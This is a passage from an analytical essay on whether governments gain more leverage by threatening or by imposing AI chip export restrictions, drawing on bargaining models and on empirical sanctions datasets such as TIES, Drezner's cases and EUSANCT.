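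The severity of a ban also matters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. But a strict ban could slow substitution if it covers the machines that B needs to make its own chips. Theory alone therefore can't determine which rate is higher, and answering the question for China requires measurements of its chip supply.

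Leverage can also fall much faster than the sender's share of the market. Clayton and colleagues find that power rises steeply as a country approaches control of the whole supply of an input, so controlling 95% gives much more power than controlling 85%. A standard formula for goods that can partly replace one another shows why. If B spends a share s of its chip budget on A's chips, losing them multiplies the cost of the computing B needs by (1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1)), where ε measures how easily B can switch. With ε set to 5 for illustration, the loss raises B's costs by 111% if A's share was 95%, by 61% if it was 85%, and by 41% if it was 75%. A therefore loses far more leverage when its share falls from 95% to 85% than when it falls from 85% to 75%.

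This suggests that a government with near-total control has the most to lose from pushing its customers towards alternatives. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a hegemon can gain power by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries then have less reason to insulate themselves. For A, a believable promise of restraint would therefore raise assurance now and slow the decline of C.

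The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes the US policy of allowing some chip exports to approved Chinese customers as an attempt to keep leverage through controlled access. It also reports critics' objection that American companies may be financing the capabilities that will make those companies obsolete. That objection matters most to a government that cares about denying China those capabilities.

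### Why the target may doubt a promise to keep selling

When an exporting country also wants to keep the target from getting AI chips, its threats to restrict exports are credible, but the target doubts its promises to keep selling.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, describe a similar trade-off for power. A stronger country's threats are more credible because it can punish refusal more easily, but its assurances are less credible because it can also make new demands later more easily. They suggest that the United States often fails at coercion partly because of its strength. Iraq's leaders before the 2003 invasion, for example, had little reason to meet American demands if they expected Washington to overthrow them anyway. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after seeking and receiving assurances that the United States would not press for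 regime change. America's 2011 military intervention against its government has arguably made such assurances harder for others to believe.

To test the theory, they surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or pressed for more. They then asked how likely China was to challenge American forces if Washington refused, and how likely if Washington gave in.

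Respondents answered on five-point scales from 0 to 4. Chinese military superiority raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.45 points and lowered that of the assurance by about 0.21. If each point is roughly 25 percentage points of probability, the threat's credibility rose by 11 percentage points and the assurance's fell by 5, a net gain of 6 for China. A record of keeping its agreement with Vietnam raised the assurance's credibility by about 9 percentage points and had no clear effect on the threat's. On this rough conversion, keeping one promise helped China at least as much as military superiority did. The kept promise also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand.

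The experiment measured American public opinion about a military threat, so the effects may be much larger or smaller for officials in Beijing deciding how to respond to a chip threat. The researchers also note that respondents were initially unsure whether China would carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for power to make the threat more credible. If a target is already nearly certain that the sender will act, more power might mainly weaken the assurance.

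Suppose A wants to deny B the chips as an end in itself, and B comes to believe this. In the formula, credibility rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and assurance falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the threat's leverage stays at 50. A ban gains nothing from the extra credibility. If the chance that relief lasts falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the ban's leverage drops from 60 to 40, so distrust can remove the ban's early advantage.

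Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this trade-off the *assurance dilemma*. He reports that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, and argues that targets often refuse because they expect punishment even if they comply. One cause is that the sender attaches several demands to the same punishment. He argues that leaders of apartheid South Africa saw little point in giving up their nuclear programme when sanctions would continue over apartheid anyway. Similarly, if A restricted chips over military technology, human rights and trade at the same time, B might satisfy one demand and still not get the chips. A could better reassure B by stating which restrictions it would drop in return for each concession.

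Even if Beijing trusted a president's promise to keep selling chips, it might expect Congress or the next president to break it. Chatham House calls recent American chip policy inconsistent, noting that President Trump relaxed controls while Congress pushed for tighter ones.

Some researchers give assurances less weight. In the model of military crises in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are widely useful because they can secure a better deal, while assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them. But a government can break a promise about chip exports by issuing a new regulation instead of going to war, so the target has more reason to worry about whether it will keep its word.

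### Why an unexecuted threat loses credibility

A threat can also lose leverage if A doesn't carry it out. Each time B refuses and A lets a deadline pass, B has more reason to think A is bluffing. B can't be sure, because a serious government might also postpone a ban, but a bluffing government always lets the deadline pass.

In the same example, B starts out 70% sure that A is serious. If a serious A would act at any given deadline half the time, B's belief that A is serious falls to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30), or 54%, after one missed deadline, 37% after two, and 23% after three. With assurance still at 0.8 and no substitution, the threat's leverage falls from 50 to 34, then 17, then 3.

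These losses can easily outweigh the advantage of slower substitution. If A fails to enforce one deadline at the start, a ban gives it more leverage than the threat for nearly three years instead of 11 months. The losses do not occur if B complies or if A has made no demand. Holding restrictions in reserve is therefore safer for A than announcing a deadline it does not intend to enforce.

There is some evidence that targets learn from a sender's past behaviour. Peterson, in *Sending a Message*, studied American sanction threats from 1971 to 2000 and found that targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down from a threat against someone else. He found weaker evidence that recently imposing sanctions made the next target more likely to give in. Backing down may therefore hurt a sender's credibility more than imposing sanctions helps it, which would favour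 making few threats.

Scholars disagree about how much reputation matters in general. *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) argues that the record of American threats in international crises contradicts the usual argument about reputation. A reply in the same publication cites evidence from alliances, government debt and economic sanctions that leaders do judge other governments by their past behaviour.

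### Enforcement and the sender's market share

The example assumes that a ban stops all sales, but the sender has to enforce it against its own firms, which would rather keep their customers. Bapat and Kwon, in *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2014), used a game-theoretic model to show that senders often have reasons not to enforce their sanctions. Strict enforcement can weaken a country's firms against foreign competitors, but firms have little reason to obey an unenforced ban. They conclude that sanctions work best when the sender has a moderate share of the target's market. A sender with a small share can do little harm, while one with a large share could do a lot, but its own firms have more to lose.

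Clayton and colleagues' finding that power is greatest near full control is compatible with Bapat and Kwon's result because the two models measure different things. Clayton and colleagues consider how much the target would lose if the sender cut it off, while Bapat and Kwon also consider whether the sender would enforce the cut-off. A country with almost the whole chip market may therefore be able to threaten serious harm but be reluctant to carry out the threat fully. It may be less reluctant if no foreign competitor is ready to take the lost sales.

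Suppose that smuggling and lax enforcement spare B a third of the harm. The ban's leverage then starts at 40 instead of 60. If B expected those leaks, the threat's leverage also falls, from 50 to 33, and the ban still starts with more leverage. But if B learns how weak the enforcement is only after the ban begins, imposing the ban reduces A's leverage by revealing that weakness. A government that doubts its ability to enforce a ban therefore has good reason to keep it as a threat, at least while the target overestimates that ability.

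The target may hide its own weakness too. Cilizoglu and Bapat (2020), in *Economic coercion and the problem of sanctions-proofing*, studied governments that borrow from abroad to withstand sanctions. Some borrow cheaply from a friendly state, while others pay interest they can barely afford. The sender can't tell which governments are paying that interest, so one that is may pretend to have a generous backer to deter sanctions. A country that relies on imported chips might similarly exaggerate the quality or output of its own factories, and A may then drop a threat that would have worked. B's claims about its progress are therefore poor evidence of how far C has fallen, and A needs independent measurements.

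The sender also bears losses for as long as the ban lasts. *International Economic Sanctions* describes a 1992 model by Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers in which sanctions succeed only if the sender can bear its losses for longer than the target can resist. Substitution makes this harder for A because B's losses shrink as it finds alternatives, while A's firms may keep losing sales to customers who have found other suppliers and might not return after the ban ends.

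### Why a sender might act early anyway

All of this assumes A wants the largest concession. If A is more worried about what B will do with the chips, waiting carries a different risk, that B will grow stronger while it keeps receiving them. Fearon used this problem of shifting power to explain preventive war, and Robert Powell took it up again in 2006.

This could rule out a bargain. Suppose two more years of chip sales would strengthen B enough that A would lose 30 in later disputes. A can't trust B to compensate it later, so B has to do so now. If the most B can offer immediately is worth 20 to A, and A gains nothing else from the sales, A is better off cutting B off today. Continuing to threaten restrictions might preserve more leverage, but B can't concede enough now to make waiting worthwhile for A.

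Sanctions can also slow a shift in power enough to remove a country's reason for preventive war against a rising rival, according to the model in *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe 2017). The paper illustrates this with two cases in which governments imposed sanctions to destroy an adversary's military capability. By the paper's reasoning, a sender should compare the result with what would have happened without sanctions, rather than with the situation before them. If B's military capability rises from 50 to 70 under a chip ban but would have reached 90 without one, the ban has worked as denial even though B is stronger than when it began.

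An export ban that holds the target back for three years may still leave it stronger after ten if the ban leads it to build a chip industry it would not otherwise have built. The case for imposing a ban early is therefore strongest when the next few years matter most, for instance if the exporter expects a military advantage gained in that time to be decisive. The case is weaker if the rivalry will last for decades and the target can eventually make the chips itself.

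A harsher ban doesn't always make war less likely. Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* reports McCormack and Pascoe's finding that moderate sanctions reduce the chance of war, while weak or very destructive ones can increase it. Substitution may also carry a risk, because a country that no longer needs its rival's chips has less to lose from a war with that rival. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) estimates that Ukraine's economic separation from Russia after 2014 reduced its exposure to the damage of a war but made conflict more likely. The estimate comes from a model of trade and diplomacy applied to a single pair of countries, so it can't establish how a chip ban would affect China.

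## How often threats and imposed sanctions have succeeded

According to bargaining theory, most concessions should come while a restriction is still only a threat. Researchers have tested this by counting how many targets in past disputes conceded before sanctions began and how many conceded afterwards. The success rates they report range from zero to 92%. Much of that variation comes from which disputes they include and what total they divide the successes by. The choice of total can determine whether threats or imposed sanctions appear more successful.

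### Collections with few threats

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott built the first large collection of sanctions cases in the 1980s. They scored each case from one to four on how far the sender got the outcome it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A case above a cutoff counts as a success, even if the sender got only part of what it wanted. Their 1990 edition lists 115 cases since 1914, 40 of them scored as successes, a rate usually given as 34%.

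The success rate has barely changed as more cases have been added. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, covers 174 cases and still finds that about a third succeeded. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* extends the record to 2014 and counts 76 successes in 224 episodes (34%), by standards he describes as tolerant. Attempts to win a modest policy change succeeded half the time (23 of 46 episodes), while attempts to stop a military adventure succeeded a fifth of the time (4 of 20).

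Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reexamined the 40 successes in the 1990 edition and accepted only five, or about 4% of all the cases. He attributed 18 of the others to the direct or indirect use of force, found no evidence in eight that the target had made the demanded concession, classed six as something other than economic sanctions, and judged three indeterminate. The 18 force cases are disputed because Hufbauer's team counts a success when sanctions contributed substantially to the outcome, whereas Pape wanted to know what sanctions achieve by themselves. His standard would be hard for chip restrictions to meet, since a government that restricts chips is usually pressing its rival with tariffs and other measures too.

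Neither figure helps much in comparing threats with imposed sanctions, because the 1990 edition contains only five threats that ended without sanctions. Its compilers scored four of the five as complete successes. Elliott acknowledged to Drezner that there were "many that we have missed". A narrow search may miss a large share of cases. Elliott's institute recorded five cases of Russian sanctions in the 1990s, 40% of them successful. When Drezner looked at the same years and included threats, he found 39 cases, 59% of them successful.

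### American trade, labour and environmental disputes

Drezner looked for threats that the sender never had to carry out by studying disputes in which American law requires the government to announce its threats. His 2003 article in the journal *International Organization* combines three collections of cases compiled by other researchers. The first covers disputes from 1975 to 1994 under Section 301, a US trade law that lets Washington retaliate against foreign trade barriers. The second covers threats since 1988 to withdraw tariff preferences from developing countries that violate core labour standards. The third covers American pressure over environmental rules since the mid-1970s.

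In all three, a concession counts as significant only if the target followed through on it. If a government changed its law but did not enforce it, Drezner classes the concession as nominal and treats it as a failure.

| Subject of the dispute | Success when the threat ended without sanctions | Success when the US imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
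| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All disputes | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Threats succeeded more often than imposed sanctions in disputes on every subject. Across all 195 disputes, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. For trade disputes alone, the figure is about one in ten, which most researchers would consider too weak to rely on. Drezner concluded that the selection effect was real and that studies of imposed sanctions had badly underestimated how well economic pressure works.

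Environmental disputes supplied 20 of the 25 successes under imposed sanctions. Without those disputes, threats that ended without sanctions succeeded in 55 of 97 cases (57%), and imposed sanctions succeeded in 5 of 22 (23%). The gap is wider than before, but it depends on very few cases of imposed sanctions.

### How TIES finds and counts cases

Drezner's cases all involve one sender and a narrow set of subjects. The current version of the TIES dataset, which Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) describe in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, is much broader. Their team searched news databases and newspaper indexes for terms such as "embargoes" and "asset freezes", then researched and summarized each dispute they found. Coders used the summaries to record who threatened whom, over what, and how the dispute ended.

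A dispute counts as a case only if a government threatened or imposed an economic restriction to change the target's policy. The case closes when the target satisfies the sender, or when the sender lifts its sanctions or clearly abandons its threat. If the coders find no mention of a threat for a year after the last news story about it, they treat the case as over.

The data cover 1,412 cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened sanctions in the other 567. The United States is the main sender in about 48% of cases. In 388 cases, the outcome is unknown or the dispute was still going on.

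Morgan and colleagues count 384 successes if success means the target fully or partly acquiesced. That is 27% of all cases and 38% of those with a known outcome. Including negotiated settlements raises the total to 576, or 41% of all cases and 56% of those with a known outcome. Coders also rated how well each side had done on a ten-point scale. Two coders often gave the same government quite different scores, but they usually agreed on which side had done better. By that measure, the sender did better in 454 cases.

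They divide successes by stage only for the definition that includes settlements. Of those 576 successes, 262 came before any sanctions and 314 came afterwards, although the bargaining models suggest that most should come before. Settlements may account for some of this, because a sender that settles has usually given something up as well. Using the same dataset, Morgan and Kobayashi left out settlements and sanctions with no recorded threat, and found 134 successes before imposition and 93 after it.

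Even with settlements counted as successes, threats have a higher success rate than imposed sanctions when each is measured only against the disputes that ended at that stage. Threats succeeded in 262 (46%) of the 567 disputes that never went past a threat, and sanctions succeeded in 314 (37%) of the 845 disputes in which they were imposed. But this method overstates how often threats succeed, because it leaves out those that failed and led to sanctions.

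### What to divide the successes by

Each of the 625 cases in Morgan and Kobayashi's sample began with a recorded threat. Targets conceded to 134 of those threats and resisted the other 491. Senders imposed sanctions after 285 of the refusals but not after the other 206. Targets then conceded in 93 of the 285 cases where sanctions were imposed.

The table shows four ways to calculate success rates from such numbers. The rates for Drezner's cases are based on the assumption that every dispute began with a threat, which is likely given the official procedures involved.

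| What the rate measures | Morgan and Kobayashi's cases | Drezner's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions before sanctions, as a share of all threats | 134 of 625 (21%) | 90 of 195 (46%) |
| Concessions before sanctions, as a share of disputes that ended without sanctions | 134 of 340 (39%) | 90 of 135 (67%) |
| Concessions under sanctions, as a share of all sanctions imposed | 93 of 285 (33%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
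| Concessions at either stage, as a share of all threats | 227 of 625 (36%) | 115 of 195 (59%) |

In Morgan and Kobayashi's sample, imposed sanctions succeeded 33% of the time. Threats succeeded 21% of the time if the total includes every threat, but 39% if it includes only disputes that ended without sanctions, which is Drezner's method. In Drezner's own data, threats have the higher success rate under both methods, but counting every threat cuts their lead from 25 percentage points to less than five.

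Drezner's method favours threats because it excludes refusals that led to sanctions when calculating how often threats succeed. Suppose country A threatens 100 targets with a ban, ten concede, and A imposes the ban on the other 90. The method counts only the ten disputes that ended without a ban, so A's threats have a 100% success rate even though 90 targets refused.

The American environmental disputes come close to this extreme. Only three of them ended with neither sanctions nor a significant concession, compared with 31 trade disputes. If all threats are counted, the environmental success rate falls from 92% to 46% (35 of 76), below the 53% for imposed sanctions. The rates for trade and labour threats become 47% and 45%, so American threats were about equally likely to win an early concession on all three subjects. The 92% is high mostly because Washington rarely dropped an environmental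 complaint.

Which row matters depends on the decision a government faces. If it is about to make a threat and wants to know how often targets give in before sanctions start, the relevant figure is the share of all threats, 21% or 46%. If it expects to follow up some refusals with sanctions, as past senders did, the overall chance of a concession was 36% in one sample and 59% in the other. A government whose threat has already failed can use the record of imposed sanctions, provided its case resembles those in which earlier senders imposed them. Drezner's rate is useful mainly in hindsight, since a government can't know beforehand which disputes will end without sanctions.

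No row measures what would happen if the same government imposed sanctions at once instead of threatening them. In Morgan and Kobayashi's sample, every target under sanctions had already refused a threat, so the targets most ready to concede were not in that group. The governments imposing sanctions had also chosen which refusals to punish and may have picked those where they expected to win. A fair test would compare similar targets, some threatened with sanctions and others sanctioned immediately.

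TIES includes sanctions with no recorded threat, but these cases may not supply the comparison missing from that test, because Morgan and Kobayashi think it likely that the senders had made threats privately. They exclude these cases because TIES lacks key information about disputes without a coded threat.

Success rates are also an imperfect measure of leverage because they depend on how much a government demands. It can fail despite having a lot of leverage if it demands too much, or succeed with very little by asking for almost nothing. Since these counts treat partial acquiescence as a success, a target that gives up a minor regulation raises the rate as much as one that gives up a weapons programme. If senders demand less when they threaten sanctions than when they impose them, threats could succeed more often and still gain less from the target.

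### Newer data that leave out economic disputes

A newer dataset, EUSANCT, covers threats and sanctions by the European Union, the United States and the United Nations from 1989 to 2015. It excludes disputes that were only about trade, economic reform or the environment. Weber (2019), in *The Imposition and Effectiveness of Sanctions*, describes 325 cases. The sender only made a threat in 116 cases, threatened and then imposed sanctions in 148, and imposed them without a recorded threat in 61. Weber and Schneider (2022), in *Post-Cold War sanctioning by the EU, the UN, and the US*, list 326 cases and find that sanctions became neither more common nor more successful over the period.

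The European Union's imposed sanctions succeeded much more often than those of the United States, but its threats succeeded less often. Almost two-thirds of the EU's 81 sanctions achieved their goals in full or in part, compared with 41% of American ones, according to the University of Konstanz's *European Union sanctions take effect*. The simplest of Weber's statistical models imply that targets conceded to roughly 40% of threats made by the United States alone and 13% of those made by the EU alone. The equivalent figures for imposed sanctions are about 39% for the United States and 64% for the EU.

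American threats and sanctions were about equally successful when every threat is counted, but European sanctions were far more successful than European threats. Weber argues that targets doubt the EU will carry out its threats because its members must agree unanimously before imposing sanctions. Some targets that would have yielded to a believable threat therefore yield only after the EU imposes sanctions. American threats are easier to believe, and the targets that resist them are harder to coerce.

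If Weber is right, a high success rate for imposed sanctions can result from weak threats. The EU's 64% success rate would then be a poor reason for a government with credible threats to impose sanctions sooner, because many of the targets that conceded to EU sanctions would have conceded to that government's threats alone.

The view that threats work better remains current among specialists. In the encyclopedia entry *Sanction threats*, Morgan (2025) concludes that sanctions look much more useful when researchers focus on the threat stage. But the entry draws on TIES, so its evidence stops in 2005.

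### How well the cases match a chip restriction

All of these collections end before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022. The TIES team had planned to continue to 2010 but stopped at 2005 because information on recent disputes was incomplete and many had not ended. A researcher adding chip disputes today would have the same difficulty. The chip controls have also lasted longer than most TIES cases with a known end date. Three-quarters of those cases ended within 2.7 years, while the chip controls were still in force in November 2026, about four years after they began.

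Nearly half of the TIES cases (672 of the 1,412) concern trade alone. Pape would not count these as sanctions. By his definitions, the United States imposes a sanction when it punishes China over human rights but fights a trade war when it punishes China over copyright, and he warns that success in trade disputes is little evidence of what pressure can achieve on political questions. Of the 186 non-trade cases that began between 2000 and 2005, 71 come from one American campaign to make other governments exempt US citizens from prosecution by the International Criminal Court.

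Drezner defends the use of trade and regulatory disputes as evidence. He points out that most of the security cases in Hufbauer's collection also involved modest demands, and that a demand that a country rewrite its own laws is political whatever the subject. He adds that higher stakes would lower the success rate of both threats and imposed sanctions, so successful cases would be just as likely to end before sanctions were imposed. That conclusion is questionable because, in the bargaining model described earlier, bans can have a higher success rate than threats when the restriction costs the sender more. The cost to the sender may well differ between a dispute over fishing rules and a ban on one of its most valuable exports.

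The form of pressure differs too. Section 301 cases and tariff preferences mostly concern access to the American market, so a target that refuses has to find other buyers, whereas a target that loses its supply of chips has to find substitutes. None of the success rates is broken down by whether the target could find substitutes.

The mismatch is greatest when the sender aims to deny the target a good. TIES lists "deny strategic materials" among the issues in a dispute, but its definition of a sanction requires an attempt to change the target's policy. Morgan and Kobayashi confirm that the dataset omits restrictions with no demand attached, which would rule out a chip ban meant only to hold back a rival's AI companies. If a coder included such a ban anyway, they would probably record it as a stalemate, even if those companies fell years behind.

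Pape classes this policy separately as a *strategic embargo*, in which a government withholds critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in an adversary's military. He treats it as a form of economic warfare and would measure its pressure by the change in the target's military production. Hufbauer's nearest category is "military impairment", in which senders succeeded in 10 of 32 episodes, or 31%. That figure is a rough guide at best, because the category includes sanctions imposed during major wars, when fighting also weakened the target's military.

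Hufbauer's figures are another reason to expect less from chip restrictions than the averages suggest. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of episodes where sender and target had been on cordial terms but in only 18% where relations were already hostile, and most of those successes also involved military force or the threat of it. Sanctions succeeded in 27% of episodes against autocracies and 47% against democracies. China is the target in about 45 TIES cases, but the published totals do not give the outcomes of those cases separately.

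Unrecorded private threats can bias the measured success rate of threats in either direction. If researchers had missed only successful threats, adding 104 of them to Morgan and Kobayashi's sample, or one for every six threats already there, would raise the rate from 21% to 33% and eliminate the lead of imposed sanctions. If instead 100 sanctions without a recorded threat had followed a private one, adding only those failed threats would lower the rate from 21% to about 18%. Nobody knows how many threats of either kind are missing. The number could be large for chips, because officials can raise licensing decisions in closed trade talks.

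A restriction that a government holds in reserve for years is even harder to find in the data. TIES closes a case if a threat drops out of the news for a year, and a later warning starts a new one. It also leaves out most standing threats, such as a law that promises sanctions against any country that tests a nuclear weapon. Morgan and colleagues had good reason to exclude these, since counting every country that never tested a weapon as a success would greatly exaggerate how well threats work. But a government that keeps selling chips may influence a rival that knows the sales could stop, even if the government never announces a threat. A dataset built from news reports of threats will usually miss that influence.

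## What makes a threat succeed

Overall success rates combine minor trade complaints with demands that a government give up weapons, so a government can't use them to judge whether its own threat is likely to work. Regression studies are more useful because they estimate how the chance of a concession changes with one factor, such as the harm a restriction would do, while holding other recorded factors constant. Most of the studies below use the TIES dataset and several share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

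### The cost to the target

In *Success of economic sanctions threats*, Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021) examined 280 disputes in which a government publicly threatened sanctions but did not impose them, counting a policy change or a negotiated settlement as a success. Coders for the TIES dataset had used news reports to rate the expected harm to the target as minor, major or severe. Each step up that scale multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 5.9. A threat with a 30% chance of success when the expected harm was minor would therefore have about a 72% chance if it were major.

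Given the estimate's standard error, the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 12. At least three-quarters of the rated cases were at the bottom of the scale, so few were severe. The sample also leaves out threats that failed and led to sanctions, as do Drezner's success rates for threats.

Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, avoided that problem. They studied 664 threats made between 1971 and 2000 and counted a threat as a failure if sanctions followed. Concerned that results in this field depend on which other factors a researcher includes, they ran a regression for every possible combination of 18 factors from earlier research, 262,143 in all. High costs to the target raised the chance of success whatever else was in the model, both for threats and for imposed sanctions. Backing from an international organisation was the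 only other factor with such consistent results at both stages.

They also found that threats to restrict exports tended to succeed less often than threats of other sanctions, although the effect was statistically significant in only about half of the models. Once imposed, export restrictions were not consistently more or less successful than other sanctions.

A government has more leverage at both stages when its restriction would hurt the target badly, so a high cost to the target does not by itself favour threatening over imposing. When Walentek and colleagues added 276 disputes in which the sender imposed sanctions, a step up in cost multiplied the odds of success by about 4.9 for threats and 3.1 for imposed sanctions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

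These estimates may not carry over to targets that can easily find other suppliers, because senders tend not to sanction them. Peksen and Peterson (2016), in *Sanctions and Alternate Markets*, found that between 1950 and 2005 the United States was less likely to sanction targets that could redirect their trade. They measured this ability by the economic size of the target's allies.

### What the target knows about the sender

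A threat might also work by revealing to the target that the sender is serious. Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013), in *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats*, tested this explanation against the simpler one that targets give in because they depend on the sender. Using a statistical model built around the bargaining game, they found robust support for the dependence explanation and no evidence that threats win concessions by revealing resolve.

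Models of this type are hard to fit. *Estimating signaling games in international relations* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2019) showed that the techniques then in use often failed to recover the true parameter values in a standard crisis game, however large the sample, because such games can have more than one equilibrium. The missing information effect may therefore be partly due to the estimation method.

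Alternatively, the target may learn about the sender's resolve from the sender's record and not from the threat. That would fit Peterson's finding that targets resisted more after the United States had recently backed down. Kleinberg (2008), in *Reputations in Economic Coercion*, looked at longer records and more senders, using a sample of 275 threats by 30 governments between 1971 and 2000. Of these, 92 ended in a concession or settlement, 98 led to sanctions, and the sender dropped the other 85.

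She gave each sender a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently it had carried out past threats against targets that resisted. Raising the score from its average of 0.69 to 0.86 increased the predicted chance of success from 29% to 38%. The effect remained after she accounted for the United States having made more than half of the threats. Walentek and colleagues included a similar measure, the sender's average commitment to its past sanctions, which TIES coders rated from 1 to 3. A one-point increase doubled the odds that a threat would succeed.

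None of these studies assigned reputations at random. Governments that carry out their threats may also choose weaker targets or make more reasonable demands, and the controls account for only part of that. In work on threats outside economics, Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, has concluded that following through "seems to carry few reputation benefits" and considerable reputation costs. On balance, the sanctions evidence still suggests a modest benefit from a record of following through and a clearer penalty for bluffing.

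Kleinberg also found that threats worked less well when the sender relied heavily on trade with the target, which would make them expensive to carry out, and when the sender was much stronger militarily. She suggests that a powerful country that threatens only sanctions may look unwilling to do more. The assurance problem may also explain the military result, since a target may doubt that a much stronger country will stop at one demand.

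### Close ties and democratic senders

Walentek and colleagues found two conditions that shift the balance between threats and imposed sanctions. One is diplomatic distance, which they measured by counting the steps between sender and target in a network of the world's formal alliances. Direct allies are one step apart, and countries that share an ally but are not allied with each other are two steps apart. The researchers reasoned that countries with close ties know more about each other's resolve, so a threat should be enough to settle a dispute.

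Distance had no clear effect on threats considered alone. But it did change how threats compared with imposed sanctions. Their estimates imply the following odds of success for imposed sanctions relative to threats that ended without them:

| Steps between sender and target | Odds for imposed sanctions, relative to threats |
|---|---|
| 1 (allies) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1.51 |

Beyond a little over two steps, imposed sanctions do better than threats. This shift comes mostly from imposed sanctions doing better against distant targets, and little from threats doing worse. The comparison overstates how well threats work at every distance, because it again leaves out those that failed and led to sanctions. Only the trend is informative, and even that could be misleading if senders impose sanctions after a refusal more often against some targets than others.

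The researchers suggest that close ties may also matter because allies can exchange private warnings, which a target might find more convincing than public ones. If so, two rivals that often use private channels could be closer in practice than the alliance network implies.

The other condition is that the sender is a democracy. An elected leader who makes a threat and backs down may lose support at home, which political scientists call an *audience cost*. A target that knows this should take the threat more seriously. Democratic senders' threats were not clearly more successful than those of other senders, but they did better relative to imposed sanctions. Threats outperformed imposed sanctions once the sender scored above about 6 on a ten-point democracy scale. Kleinberg found no effect of democracy on threats, but 88% of her cases had democratic senders, which left few others for comparison.

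### Clear demands and security issues

Threats succeed more often when the target knows exactly what to do. In Kleinberg's data, a threat that specified both the demand and the punishment had a 44% predicted chance of success, against 29% for a vaguer one. Morgan and Kobayashi found a similar effect in 434 threats from TIES, though they measured only the clarity of the demand. Their estimated effect would raise a 10% chance of success to 32%, for example. However, senders may be clearest when they ask for something small. If so, some of the higher success rate is due to the smaller demand rather than to clarity.

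Adding demands to a threat seems to make it less likely to succeed. Bapat and colleagues found that when several issues were at stake, threats tended to succeed less often and imposed sanctions more often. Threats also tended to succeed more often when the target was offered something in return. Neither result was significant in every model, but both fit the idea that a target concedes more readily when it can see how conceding would end the dispute.

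Security issues make concessions harder to get. Kleinberg found that 14 of 70 threats (20%) over matters such as military influence or territory succeeded, compared with 78 of the other 205 (38%). Her regressions only marginally supported this difference after she controlled for other factors.

Morgan and Kobayashi found a clearer gap between security and other issues. Their basic estimates imply that, when the sender expected only minor costs, 23% of threats over other issues succeeded, but only 11% of those over security did. Bapat and colleagues also report that the importance of the issue has a robust effect, but their article is unclear about the direction. They list important issues among the factors that help threats, yet conclude that senders do better overall when the issues matter less.

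### Six predictions of the bargaining model

Morgan and Kobayashi tested whether governments bargain as the Morgan and Miers model describes. Earlier research had confirmed the model's broad predictions, such as that targets concede more when sanctions would hurt them more. Those predictions could be true for other reasons, so the researchers derived six narrower ones that depend on each side anticipating what the other will do. They tested the first two on all the threats in their sample, the next two on the threats that targets refused, and the last two on the imposed sanctions.

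| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Threats succeed more when sanctions would cost the sender little | Supported in the basic test, but not clearly after adding controls |
| Threats succeed more when the issue matters more to the sender | Opposite result |
| Senders impose more often when sanctions would cost the target little | Opposite result |
| Senders impose more often when the issue matters to the target | No clear effect |
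| Imposed sanctions succeed more when they cost the sender a lot | No support, and the opposite result in one model |
| Imposed sanctions succeed more when the issue matters less to the sender | No clear effect in the main tests, marginal support in some others |

They repeated the tests excluding trade disputes, counting settlements as successes, and correcting for the way cases drop out at each stage. The results changed little. They concluded that senders and targets seem to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory requires.

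Their alternative is the adjustment account described earlier, in which firms evade a sanctions law or pay once to adapt to it. A government controls its own aid budget and army, but it can restrict trade only through private firms. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues point out in *Understanding economic sanctions* (2021) that firms may be able to disguise their trade by routing it through subsidiaries in other countries.

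On this account, announcing a sanction has almost no effect unless the government can investigate and prosecute violators. Once firms have adjusted, the two governments may keep making statements about the sanctions for years, but neither has much influence over the other.

Defenders of the bargaining view can reply that the tests were weak because few senders expect sanctions to hurt them much. The average rating in TIES is 1.06 on the scale from 1 to 3, so at most about 6% of the rated cases are above minor. If the same share applies to the 285 imposed sanctions in Morgan and Kobayashi's sample, the fifth prediction was tested on no more than about 16 such cases.

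The measure of importance has a different problem. The two researchers assumed that military action, territorial disputes and the supply of weapons to others are the issues that matter most to senders, but they also listed all three among the issues that matter most to targets. A target that values its policy more is more likely to be tough, so the model could explain why threats over these issues fail more often.

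The third result can also be reconciled with the model. If a more damaging restriction turns some tough targets into weak ones, a sender that would otherwise have backed down may have reason to impose it.

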